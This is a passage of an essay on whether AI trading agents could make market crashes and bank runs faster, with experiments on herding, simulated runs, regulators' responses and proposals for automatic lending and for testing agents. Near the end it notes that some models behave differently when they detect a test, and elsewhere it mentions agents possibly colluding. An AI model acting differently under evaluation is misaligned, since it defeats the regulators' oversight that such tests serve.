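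Real agents fall between these extremes, perhaps closer to the second. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters were equally correlated, their correlation would be nearly 0.7. The paper also cites a simulation in which AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike. Funds that buy better models might therefore reduce their own risk while increasing the market's.

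Feedback can then turn a shared mistake into a crash. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) notes that earlier research on shared models mostly looked at single decisions. But in a market, the first sales lower the price that every other agent sees, so one misreading can lead to another. *Agentic Trading* (2026) gives the example of stop-losses, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Agents with similar training may set them at similar levels and all sell at once.

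The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will make crises faster and more intense. In the model in *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, AI investors process information better, share common data and act faster, which makes the switch from calm to crisis more abrupt. This is because each investor in a run tries to leave before the others. People hear the news at different times and hesitate, so a run might take a week. AI agents that receive the news together and expect one another to leave might do so within an hour. Even if the same investors left, the central bank would lose the week it needed to check who was solvent.

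### Evidence that AI traders herd less

In the best experiment on the other side, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*) repeated a 2009 study using language models in place of its 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and can buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who would make the same trade whatever the signal showed is ignoring it, and is herding if that trade follows the crowd.

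In the version where following the crowd never pays, people traded regardless of their signal 19% of the time and the AI agents 9.4%. The agents that did so always traded against the crowd. In a version where the price adjusts more slowly and following the crowd sometimes pays, the figures were 12% for people and zero for the AI agents, which followed their own signals 97% of the time. On this evidence, AI traders would produce fewer of the bubbles that form when people buy because others are buying.

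But the agents avoided herding partly through poor reasoning. In one case, the price was 62 after several other traders had bought. An agent with a bad signal valued the asset at 30 and sold. If it had taken the earlier purchases into account, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when following the crowd was profitable, they traded regardless of their signal 59.5% of the time, and their average profit rose from about 4 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Trading firms would want that profit, so the agents they use may be closer to the version that herds.

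The agents were also less logical than they appear in the main results. In a 2026 presentation, Hansen and Lee reported that the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 98.5% to 50.8% when they swapped the signals' colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may not make this mistake.

Other simulations have produced conflicting results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders relied more on an asset's underlying value than people do and didn't produce the large bubbles that people create in the laboratory. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and produced bubbles. None of the studies it reviewed had measured herding by agents in live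 trading.

Hansen and Lee's result also does little to weaken Danielsson's argument. If a hundred agents each study the news carefully and reach the same wrong conclusion, they aren't herding in the study's sense, but they will still all sell. Hansen and Lee point this out but don't try to measure it.

### A simulated run, and machines that read the central bank

Runs depend on what investors expect one another to do. Anand and Kazinnik's team put AI investors in a fund where those who leave early reduce what is left for everyone else. As theory predicts, they all left when the fund was very weak and all stayed when it was very strong. Between those extremes, their behaviour depended on the kind of AI.

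Algorithms that learned by trial and error left the fund too often when there was a risk of default, even when staying would have paid more on average. A few bad outcomes affected their choices for a long time, much as early losses led the trading algorithms to avoid aggressive orders. Language models avoided this error because they worked out the average result. But when the fund was of middling strength, copies of a model with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. When each copy got a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength, the copies behaved more consistently, each leaving when its estimate fell below a similar level.

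This means that how a central bank releases information could affect whether a run happens. But the experiment didn't include a central bank, so we can't conclude from it that vaguer statements would calm real markets. An official promise to lend might give the agents the common expectation they lacked, which would be worth testing.

Software already reads central bank statements closely. In December 2023 the Federal Reserve inserted the word "any" before "additional policy firming", and its chair, Jerome Powell, explained that interest rates were probably at or near their peak. A language model can spot such a change in a moment. In a 2023 study, Yuriy Gorodnichenko, Tho Pham and Oleksandr Talavera used software to score the emotion in Fed chairs' voices at press conferences. They found that share prices tended to rise when the chair sounded more positive, even after accounting for the chair's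 words.

A human trader who misreads a central bank's statement moves the market a little, and others bet against the mistake. If most traders use the same few models, they could all trade on the same misreading before a press officer can correct it. A central bank could reduce this risk by testing a draft on the main models and rewriting any sentence they read differently from its staff. It shouldn't choose whichever wording gets the best market reaction, because that would teach investors to discount what it writes, just as a company would by filing the best-scoring of 200 drafts. The public and legislators also need to understand the statement to judge whether the central bank is doing its job.

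### What the authorities have done

Officials have become more worried as agents have improved. In 2024 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents" could collude or worsen volatility (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank had so far seen no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could also threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

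Most of this concern is still about the future. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. About 46% had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the functions the financial system depends on most.

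In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, suggested building a "digital twin" to simulate the whole financial system, and asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Breeden thought a person couldn't realistically approve everything agents do. Breeden's most immediate worry was cyberattacks, and the Bank's plans reflect that. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that advanced AI will feature in the Bank's 2027 stress test, but the test concerns cyber incidents and disrupted services, so it won't show whether trading agents sell at the same time.

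In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. It aims to compare them with simple rule-based traders, find what makes them act alike, see how they behave under stress and test interventions. The project is still under way, and its published aims don't include studying how agents read central bank statements.

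The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies, consulted in June on how firms should adopt AI. The resulting 12 practices cover management oversight, testing and the handling of incidents. They should help individual firms, but they don't stop many well-managed firms from buying the same model. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, warned in February 2025 that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on the same strategies and feed bubbles and crashes. The Fed's most useful contribution since then is probably Hansen and Lee's research, though it doesn't represent the Fed's official view.

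### Support that pays out by rule

Danielsson and Uthemann have also suggested that central banks may need facilities that lend automatically once stress passes a set level, because a committee would take too long to decide. The Federal Reserve already does part of this by offering overnight loans against US government bonds, at a published rate, to firms it has approved in advance. It doesn't have to judge a firm's solvency when the firm borrows, because the collateral is easy to value and sell.

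Automatic lending against government bonds would work at almost any speed, but it would do little for a bank whose money is in business loans. The central bank can value some of those loans beforehand and decide how much it would lend against them. AI could update the valuations every day. But if the valuation model made the same errors as the models that had led everyone to buy the loans, the central bank would lend too much exactly when the loans turned out to be bad.

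A guaranteed loan also encourages firms to prepare less. Suppose a fund keeps $10 billion in cash for emergencies and could earn an extra three percentage points, or $300 million a year, by investing it. If a facility will always lend the fund that amount at a penalty of five percentage points, borrowing it for two weeks costs about $19 million extra. The fund will invest the cash and rely on the facility. The high interest rate Bagehot recommended doesn't prevent this, so the central bank would have to charge a yearly standby fee or require firms to keep the cash.

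Firms would look for ways around a rule that triggers central bank lending automatically, as they do with other written rules. If lending starts when a bond's price has fallen 5% in an hour, a firm short of cash gains by pushing a 4.8% fall past 5%. A committee can refuse to lend to a firm that does this, but it needs time to find out. In September 2022 the Bank of England had about five days between the start of a slump in British government bonds and its decision to buy them, and the purchases steadied the market. The best arrangement may be an automatic facility that lends against safe collateral for a day or two, long enough for people to decide what else to do.

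### Testing the agents that firms use

Simulations with general-purpose models can't settle whether central banks can steady machine-speed markets, because firms will give the agents they deploy their own instructions, data and limits. The Bank of England already runs exercises in which financial firms describe how they would respond to a shock and then to one another's responses. It could repeat one of these exercises with copies of the firms' agents, in a test market cut off from real trading, and measure how much they sold in the first hour.

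If the agents sold 10% of what they held and human traders with the same news sold 15%, the fear of machine-speed crises would look exaggerated. If the agents sold 60%, the Bank could replace half of them with agents that use other models and run the shock again. A large drop in selling would show that shared models were the cause and that limiting their use might help. If selling hardly fell, the cause would more likely be something all the agents still had in common, such as their rules on losses. The Bank would have to disguise the exercise, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

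Regulators could check the simulation against live trading. European rules already make firms record which algorithm was responsible for each order, so regulators could ask them to record the underlying model as well. They could then see whether agents from different firms tend to take the same side of trades. If agents buy in half of their trades overall, but in 90% of their trades in some shares and 10% in others, they are trading in the same direction, though their shared view of those shares may be correct.

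A central bank can test how well it makes quick lending decisions without waiting for AI traders. It could give its staff a real bank's records, with the name removed, and one hour to decide whether to lend and against what collateral. The test should include some banks that later proved insolvent. If the one-hour decisions were nearly as good as those of a team given a week, faster runs would be manageable. If they were much worse, the central bank would need to do more of the valuation in advance or find a way to slow runs down.
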